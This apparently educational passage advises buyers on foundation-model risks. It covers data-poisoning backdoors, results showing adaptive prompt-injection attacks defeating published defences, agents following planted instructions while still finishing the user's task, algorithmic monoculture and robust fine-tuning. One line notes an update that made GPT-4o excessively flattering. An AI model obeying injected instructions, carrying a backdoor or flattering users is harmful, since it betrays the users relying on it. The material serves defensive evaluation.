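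In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether huge datasets dilute the effect of a few harmful documents. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger.

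The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. In fine-tuning, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

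The finding comes from a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and a more complicated one might need more poisoned documents. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. The team did not test whether these backdoors survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and in a related experiment more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a large training set makes poisoning impractical. A backdoor in a base model can also spread to the many products built on it.

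### How to measure a defence

A tester needs to know how often attacks succeed, how much the defence reduces ordinary performance, and whether the defence still works when attackers adapt to it.

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The tester should define success in advance as a specific harmful action, such as a payment to an unapproved account. The scoring method can change the result a lot. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on realistic computer tasks and scored each run both with a language model and with software that looked for evidence of harm, such as a changed password file. The language model judged that 12.6% of attacks on GPT-5.4 had succeeded, while the software found 19.6%. When checked against human reviewers, the single language model tended to miss successful attacks, and a committee of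 three models agreed with the reviewers much better.

A low success rate can also result from incomplete testing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the study by the judge's count, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short.

The tester should then measure performance on ordinary tasks with and without the defence, since an agent that refuses every task would have a perfect security score. Nguyen and colleagues found that explicit warnings in the prompt cut the average success rate of a set of particularly successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. The warnings raised task completion by 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B, so a company can't tell from the average whether such a warning would help or hurt its own agent.

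Those attacks were fixed in advance, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and revises the attack based on the results. Nasr and colleagues used automated search, reinforcement learning and human contestants to attack 12 published defences in this way. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Against one defence, which marks off parts of the prompt, the success rate rose from about 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones.

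Attacks succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice and compares its actions. Automated search beat it 76% of the time without details of how it worked, and 95% of the time with them. People also outperformed automated search on a selected set of cases, where the search succeeded in 69% and the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

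Later studies found the same problem, though not always as severe. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average attack success rate across defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups against an attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and the only one that did not was a filter in the surrounding software.

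For a serious test, a buyer can follow the protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which gives the attacker the defence's rules and compares the defended agent's task performance with an undefended agent's. Even if all 200 attempts in a test fail, the true success rate could be as high as 1.5% (with 95% confidence), assuming the attempts are a random sample of what the attacker can do. A more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

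### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for a model f that makes the average error small. Adversarial training makes the error small under the worst change the attacker is allowed to make:

min over f of the average of [ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

Here L is the error, and T is a set of changes that leave the right answer y the same. At each step, the software searches T for the change that most increases the current model's error, then adjusts the model to reduce that error. Training takes a lot of computation because of this search.

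For small changes to images, this works fairly well. Zaremba and colleagues cite a model with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples, that correctly classifies 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 71% under a strong standard attack with ε = 4/255. The undefended networks above did far worse, though the attacks on them allowed changes twice as large.

The method is harder to apply to language, because nobody can list every misleading thing a stranger might write. Some developers instead train on a collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences of this kind, and all three failed. Against one of them, MetaSecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when developers search for new attacks throughout training, and then only against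 the kinds of attack they search for. A buyer should therefore ask which attacks the developer trained against and how it generated them.

### A certificate from random noise

Adversarial training can't rule out an attack that nobody has found. Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the prediction. It works with both traditional classifiers and foundation models.

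1. The tester makes many copies of a picture and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The classifier labels each noisy copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.
3. From the votes, the tester calculates p, a cautious lower limit on the chance that a noisy copy gets that label.
4. If p is above one half, the answer can't change for any alteration of length less than

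R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily. If an attacker makes a change of length d, the label's share of the votes can fall no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

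Suppose σ is 0.5 and 925 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "truck". The tester can be 99% confident that p is at least 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28, the certificate is

R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64

No change shorter than 0.64 can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. But 0.64 is a small distance for a picture with 150,000 colour values. If the change is spread evenly, each value can move by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The benchmark attacks on CLIP could move each value by up to 8 steps, which can add up to a length of about 12.

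More noise can give a larger certificate, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise. Pretraining can help, and Zaremba and colleagues mention work that uses a pretrained image generator to remove the noise before classification. The certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can have one too. It also doesn't cover a planted instruction, because the harm a sentence does has little to do with how many characters it changes. Certificates may be useful for a hospital's image classifier, but a company with an email agent needs another defence.

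### Checking where training data came from

Developers can make poisoning harder by recording each document's source and collection date, and by checking that nobody has changed it since. A lender can do this fairly easily for its loan files. For web data, Souly and colleagues' work suggests that checking most of the data isn't enough. Even if a developer had verified 99.99% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, the remaining 26 million tokens would be about 60 times the combined length of the 250 poisoned documents.

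Origin checks also can't show that a trusted source is harmless. Souly and colleagues call for more research into two other defences, filtering data before training and searching for backdoors afterwards. But they also cite a study in which a model learned a hidden response that never appeared in its training data, so a filter looking for that response would find nothing.

Most buyers can't inspect a foundation model's pretraining data, but they can control their fine-tuning data, where a few poisoned examples can also have an effect. A company that fine-tunes on customer messages should therefore limit how many examples come from any one outside source.

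### Do larger models or longer reasoning help?

Larger models are not reliably harder to attack. In *INFUSE*, the larger Llama and Gemma models resisted injections better than the smaller ones, but the Qwen models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5 followed injections in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary part of the job. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was finished would usually have missed the attack.

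Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attack, and with 13 models the link could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. The researchers conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

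Some newer models are much more resistant. When Dziemian's team replayed successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), injections succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three small open models, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. These models differ in age, size and training, so we can't tell from these results which of those factors explains the difference.

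The evidence on longer reasoning is more encouraging, at least for fixed attacks. Zaremba and colleagues found that when the rules were clear, giving OpenAI's o1 models more time to reason made attacks succeed less often, and in many cases almost never. Extra reasoning helped less when it was debatable whether a request broke the rules, because attackers could find wordings that the rules didn't clearly cover.

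Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. The prompt had told the model to ignore such instructions, so part of the benefit probably came from having more time to apply that rule.

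Longer reasoning helped much less against a trained attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Terra with an attacking model trained against it. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high reduced the attacker's success rate from 19.4% to 17.6% with one attempt, and from 48.4% to 43.6% with ten. Buyers should test longer reasoning against an adaptive attacker before paying for it as a security measure.

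Longer reasoning can even do harm if attackers can see it. Suppose each token of reasoning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret. The chance of at least one leak in L tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^L

which is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in practice. When they checked the reasoning itself for secrets that the model was supposed to protect, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance fell by roughly 60% as its reasoning grew longer. Hiding the reasoning helps, but not if the model can use tools while it reasons, because a harmful action can then happen before the final answer appears.

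## Measuring failures shared by many systems built on one model

The tests described so far score one system at a time. But a person who applies to three lenders mainly needs at least one of them to get their case right.

Suppose three lenders use separate models, each of which wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, and the errors are independent. Someone refused by one lender can usually borrow from another, and only 0.1% of good applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) are refused by all three. If the lenders all switch to products built on one foundation model that wrongly refuses the same 8% of good applicants each time, each lender has a more accurate model, but 80 times as many good applicants are refused by all three.

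In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The harm in the example is called outcome homogenization, where several systems fail the same people more often than expected by chance. Real cases fall between the example's two extremes because separate models have some errors in common, and products built on one model can also differ in some of their errors.

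### Why firms may all choose the same algorithm

A shared algorithm can also hurt the firms that use it, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

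In an invented example, one outstanding applicant competes with many ordinary ones. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 58% of the time and second 15% of the time. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, assuming that independent rankings almost never put the same ordinary applicant first.

| This firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
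|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 37.5% | 35.5% |
| The algorithm | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The algorithm gives each firm a better chance whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 36.5% chance, lower than the 37.5% each had when both used recruiters. When both use the same ranking, the firm that hires second gets only the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own recruiter would have made an independent first choice.

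Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of recruiter accuracy, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each list's first choice is better on average than its second. It also assumes that a firm that hires second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The harm can occur without any sudden change in the economy, but a large enough gain in accuracy outweighs it. If the algorithm in the example ranked the outstanding applicant first 80% of the time, both firms would be better off sharing it.

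### The ratio of observed to expected failures

To measure the harm to individuals, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compare how often all the systems fail someone with how often they would do so if their failures were independent:

homogenization = share of people whom all k systems fail / (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₖ)

Here e₁ to eₖ are the systems' error rates. If three systems each have a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, all three should fail the same person 0.1% of the time. If all three actually fail 3% of people, the ratio is 30. Independent errors would give a ratio of 1, and the highest possible ratio in this example is 100, when all three systems fail exactly the same people.

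*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compares three commercial services on each of eleven datasets. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold these services between 2020 and 2022. The ratios below are calculated from the published error rates for three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three fail | Expected if independent | Ratio |
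|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | about 260 |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.9 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3.0 |

Although separate companies sold the services, they failed together on all eleven datasets more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A buyer therefore can't assume that models from different developers fail on different cases. Spoken commands had the fewest cases that all three services failed, but by far the highest ratio of observed to expected joint failures, because accurate systems have a very low expected rate. Testers should report both the ratio and the share of cases that every system fails.

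People share errors too. Toups and colleagues also compared skin-disease models with board-certified dermatologists and found that the dermatologists' outcomes were more alike than the models'. But the models' outcomes were more alike on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists' were about equally alike on both.

### Does sharing a foundation model make failures more alike?

*Picking on the Same Person* first tested the effect of sharing training data. The researchers trained traditional models, including logistic regressions and boosted trees, to predict outcomes such as a person's employment and health insurance. They trained the models for the different tasks either on data about the same people or on data about different people from the same dataset. Using the same people generally raised the ratio but barely changed the error rates, so testing accuracy alone would not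 have revealed the difference.

Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. The researchers built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some from scratch, trained linear probes on CLIP for others, and fully fine-tuned CLIP for the rest. Failures were most similar among the models trained from scratch, less similar among the linear probes, and least similar among the fine-tuned models. The researchers had expected the models trained from scratch to have the least similar failures. One possible reason for the result is that these models learned only from the celebrity photographs and so learned the same quirks, while CLIP's broader pretraining made this less likely.

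With RoBERTa, a language model, linear probes again had more similar failures than fully fine-tuned models. But models tuned with a method that changes only 0.08% of RoBERTa's parameters had failures about as similar as those of models with all parameters changed. So the number of parameters two products share is a poor guide to how similarly they will fail.

These experiments suggest that how a company adapts a foundation model matters, and that separate traditional models can fail in very similar ways if they learn from the same narrow data. They don't settle what would happen if three banks built loan products on one model, because each system in the experiments did a different task.

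Real hiring records support the second point. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics used the game data to train 555 models for 1,746 positions. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if their decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected for all four. The actual share was 10%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. Positions that share a model give the same person the same result, but some people were rejected for every position even when different models assessed them.

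The researchers also simulated what would happen if people applied more widely. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The researchers then reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, which did not all use one vendor. Rejections in that experiment were close to what independent decisions would produce. The jobs and applicants differed between the two datasets, so the vendor may not explain the whole difference. The hiring records also don't show which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

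### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Using foundation models from several developers may give a sector only limited protection against shared failures, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more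 capable.

Newer models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

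Some of this overlap may arise because, if a few questions are hard for every model, even unrelated models will tend to fail on them together. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data that Kim's team had used. When they allowed for differences in difficulty between questions, most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative.

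But adjusting for question difficulty can hide real similarity between models. Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that only one family of models finds hard can look hard in general. When they analysed random forests (a traditional model made of many decision trees) on their own, the forests' errors seemed unrelated. Once they added other kinds of model to the comparison, they found that the forests did share errors.

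The cause of shared failures matters to someone deciding whether a different developer's model would help, because switching won't help much if the questions are hard for any model. For someone who already relies on two models, the raw overlap in failures matters more, because a backup that fails on the same case is no use, whatever the cause.

### What shared errors do to voting and backups

Suppose a hospital takes the majority answer of three models, each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

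0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

so voting raises accuracy from 90% to 97.2%. If all the errors coincide, accuracy stays at 90%. In between, suppose that a common cause makes all three models fail on 5% of cases, and that their remaining errors are independent. The majority is then right about 94.2% of the time, so the hospital gets a little over half the improvement it expected.

A common cause of errors also makes a backup model less useful. If the two models' errors were independent, the second would fail on 10% of the cases the first got wrong, but with the common cause it would fail on about 53% of them. A buyer can measure this figure by running both models on the same labelled cases and calculating the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats.

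Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. A common summary is the number of effective votes, which for k models whose errors have an average correlation φ is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With φ = 0.391, the nine models were worth 2.18 effective votes, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one. Some of these items are ambiguous even to people, so not every "error" is a clear mistake. The number of effective votes measures how much information the panel adds, and can't be converted directly into accuracy.

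In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, a majority vote of three judges with 92% accuracy and independent errors would have been about 98% accurate, but the three leading models reached only 93.3%. On a second dataset, the vote was 68% accurate, below the average member's 71%. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, so adding five weaker judges to a panel of six leading ones raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the best three-model panel's 93.3%. A backup needs to be accurate and to make different errors from the main model. The lender's old boosted trees might be worth testing as a backup before it pays for a second language model.

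Voting among models works much better when a question has many possible wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used models from different families to choose among one model's solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. Selecting by their agreement gave a correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the most common answer from repeated runs of the one model. Wrong numerical answers tend to differ, and the models never all agreed on the same wrong answer. On a test with up to ten fixed options, they all chose the same wrong option for 14.3% of questions. A company that has a person review only the questions on which models disagree would miss all of those errors.

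### Depending on one provider

A shared model can also stop working for everyone at once. Suppose three hospitals each run their own system, which is down 0.5% of the time. All three will be down together for about four seconds a year if their outages are independent, but for about 44 hours a year if they all depend on one provider that is down 0.5% of the time. For much of June 10, 2025, a fault at OpenAI disrupted both ChatGPT and the interface that other companies' products use.

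Providers also change and withdraw models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then reversed it within days. That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after complaints. A bank can keep its own boosted trees unchanged for years, but if it rents a model, it may have to retest its product whenever the provider changes or withdraws that model.

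Using several suppliers doesn't help if they all rent the same model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that a model's flaws can reach every product built on it. Buyers should ask each supplier which base model and version it uses, whether it can keep that version fixed, and how much notice it gives of changes. They should also test a backup in advance, either with a different provider or on their own computers. The section on safeguards covers monitoring for unannounced changes.

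### The case for sharing a model

A shared model can be easier to test thoroughly than many separate ones. Suppose a fault affects one scan in 10,000. A hospital that checks 1,000 scans has about a 10% chance of encountering it. If fifty hospitals using the same model each check 1,000 scans and pool their results, the chance rises to about 99%. One repair by the developer can then help all of them.

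If everyone uses one model, each corrected error helps someone who had no other system to turn to. Corrections to separate systems do this less often. Toups and colleagues followed three commercial services and found that when one improved, on average only 10% of the errors it corrected were cases that both rivals also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service corrected 303 errors on one dataset, and none of them was a case that all three services had failed.

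In hiring, the limited number of jobs also matters. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by different language models. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. But in a second simulation, with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, half the applicants would go without a job whichever models the firms used. When every firm used the same model, the people hired got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. The firms did worse, because they were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had rated highest.

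Some researchers therefore think the danger is overstated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that someone is shut out everywhere, but takes more seriously the objection that one algorithm uses less information than many. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss of overall welfare in one kind of hiring market and concludes that the risk there doesn't seem grave. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but rarely all excluded the same person.

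The argument about limited jobs doesn't apply to medicine, where a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't prevent another from getting one. The case for hospitals sharing a model is that they can pool their testing and the developer can repair a fault once for many of them. These benefits depend on how hospitals use the model. A hospital that has fine-tuned its own copy won't receive the developer's repair automatically, and a bad update can reach every other hospital as quickly as a good one. Hospitals that keep their test results to themselves still share the model's faults, but without the benefit of pooled testing.

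## Fine-tuning without losing robustness

A hospital or company that fine-tunes a foundation model on its own data usually gets better results on its ordinary cases, but the model may lose some of the robustness that made it attractive. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned one of OpenAI's larger CLIP models on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, while average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.3% to 68.6%.

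The loss depends on how much the new images differ from the fine-tuning data. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, from 61.9% to 70.6%. Its accuracy on paintings, cartoons and other renditions fell from 77.6% to 65.6%. A test on slightly different data can therefore show a gain even when the model has become worse on very different data.

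### How narrow data distorts general features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traces the loss of robustness to the new last layer. Engineers usually start this layer from random values or zeros and train it together with the rest of the network. While the last layer is still poor, training also changes the pretrained features to reduce the error, but it changes them only for the kinds of input in the task data.

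A tiny invented network shows the effect. It has two inputs, one feature and a last layer v:

f(x) = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The last layer starts at v = 0. x₂ is 0 in every training example, like the darkness feature in the earlier daytime photographs.

A linear probe changes only v, which rises to 1, so the network is right on every input. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until v · b₁ = 1. With very small steps, v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts, so training ends at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. Since x₂ is always 0 in the training data, b₂ never changes. The network then computes x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is right on all the training data but wrong in the dark.

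Kumar's team proved a more general result for two-layer linear networks, then tested real networks. On one set of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images about 13% further than those of shifted images. That agrees with the theory, but the difference is too small to show that distortion explains the whole loss. Stopping training earlier didn't solve the problem. Even when the researchers used the shifted test results to choose the stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy under shift, compared with 67.1% for linear probes.

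Full fine-tuning does worse than a linear probe on shifted data only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning beat a linear probe on the shifted animal pictures by 71% to 66%. It also won, by 92.3% to 82.7%, on a test set that closely matched the training data.

### Train the last layer first

The first remedy is to train a linear probe, then unfreeze the rest of the network and continue training from there. In the tiny network, v would already be 1 when the second stage began, so no error would remain to distort the feature.

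Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten shifted test sets, including satellite images from other continents and four of the ImageNet variants. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Like the training data | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Last layer first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The two-stage method adds little training time because the extra stage trains only one layer. It should help less when the last layer is already good before training, for example when engineers build it from CLIP's text embeddings of the class descriptions.

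### Average the old and new weights

Wortsman's team fine-tuned CLIP in the ordinary way, then averaged each of its parameters with the original value:

new weights = (1 − α) · original + α · fine-tuned

At α = 0 this is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. These are the results for the CLIP model described at the start of this section, in percent:

| α | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
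|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 |

The equal mixture beat both of the models it combines on both measures. Raising the mixing coefficient from 0.25 to 0.75 gains 2.8 points on ImageNet but loses 3.0 under shift. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when an engineer knows nothing about the shift to come. Trying other values takes little compute because it needs no retraining, and the finished model takes no more compute to run than either of the original two.

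A fine-tuned network starts from the original's weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two, so their weights can be averaged. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a useless one. When engineers fine-tune only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. The original tended to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ordinary ones, so the better model for each kind of image often determined the combined prediction.

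Later tests support the method, though the gains vary. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, averaging raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy on three shifted datasets from 60.4% to 66.6%. When *MERGETUNE* (2026) applied averaging to a linear probe on a small CLIP model, the gain was only 1.2 points, probably because a linear probe leaves most of the network unchanged.

Averaging also can't restore a skill the original model never had. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that the original CLIP was about 50% accurate, roughly chance, on Camelyon, a set of medical images. But averaging can help even when the original model is weak. Wortsman's team gained 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 on wildlife photographs, where the original scored below 30%. Averaging requires both sets of weights, which a company that fine-tunes a rented model through its provider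 may not have.

### Restrict how far the weights move

Engineers can also keep the model close to the original during training. The simplest way is to add a penalty to the training error:

task error + λ · (sum of squared changes in the weights)

A larger penalty strength λ keeps the weights closer to their old values. EWC, a variant, penalises changes more heavily in the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A low learning rate also helps keep the weights close to their old values, because it makes each training step smaller.

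It is hard to choose how tight the restriction should be. Wortsman's team found two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but differed by as much as 8 points under shift. An engineer who looked only at task accuracy couldn't have told which model was more robust. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with the length of training. As CLIP trained longer, it fitted the task data better but did worse on shifted data.

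In Wortsman's experiments, no value of the penalty or the learning rate beat averaging. Two newer methods that limit how far the weights move, TPGM and SPD, come closer. They reached 65.5% and 64.9% on three shifted datasets, compared with 66.6% for averaging, with about the same ImageNet accuracy.

For language models, limiting changes in the outputs may be more useful. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers. Both did about equally well on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved much more of the models' earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original model's. A company with access to both models' probabilities can measure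 that distance on its own task data as an early warning of forgetting.

### Mix in broader data

The last remedy is to draw part of each training batch from a broader collection, so that the network keeps training on inputs outside the task. The content of the extra data matters as well as its breadth. The 64 edited pictures used to train CLIP to recognise blond hair made it more robust because they removed a bias.

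Mixing general examples into the fine-tuning data only partly protects a model's other abilities. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) adapted seven language models with up to 80 billion parameters to law and medicine. Half of the 60,000 examples in their supervised training sets were general, but the models still lost abilities outside the two fields. Changing the data mixture helped some abilities and not others, while limiting changes to the weights reduced both the losses and the gains from fine-tuning. Training on preferences between answers caused smaller losses and sometimes restored part of what supervised training had lost.

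Such losses are easy to miss. One of their legal models improved by less than 1% on both a standard knowledge test and a standard instruction-following test, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

### Do models with more pretraining data lose more?

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduces ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark built from eight shifted versions of ImageNet. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one version, measured its accuracy on the other seven, and repeated this for each version. The table compares networks of the same design, all trained on ImageNet's labels before the test. The accuracies are percentages calculated from the published results.

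| Pretraining data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, over 1 million images | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-21K, 14 million | 57.8 | 52.3 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, 400 million | 60.6 | 22.6 |
| LAION-2B, 2 billion | 61.5 | 23.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the model with the most pretraining data was almost 19 points ahead of the one with the least, but afterward it was about 21 points behind. The last two models began as CLIP and the others as ordinary classifiers, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the loss also grew with pretraining data among CLIP models of one smaller design, from 7.3 points with 100 million images to 33.0 with 2 billion. Small fine-tuning sets made the loss worse.

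However, these results depend heavily on the training settings. The researchers had used an optimiser and learning rate that are standard for ImageNet classifiers. When they switched to the gentler settings common for CLIP, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1 and still learned the task data almost perfectly. It still lost more than the models pretrained on labelled ImageNet pictures, which changed by less than 3 points, but it finished at about 56.7%, at least ten points above the model pretrained on the smallest dataset.

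The benchmark shows that an engineer can ruin one of the largest pretrained models by reusing the settings from an older classifier, but it doesn't show that a buyer should avoid these models.

The remedies gave mixed results under the harsh settings. For the LAION-2B model, training the last layer first barely helped, probably because its last layer was already trained, and the model still lost 37.1 points. An equal average of old and new weights lost 21.6 points, and a mixture with 90% of the original weights lost only 2.4. But Hwang and colleagues chose the 90% share by searching the test results, which makes the loss look smaller than it should. A linear probe lost just 2.0 points but learned the new task less well.

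### Language models trained to sound warmer

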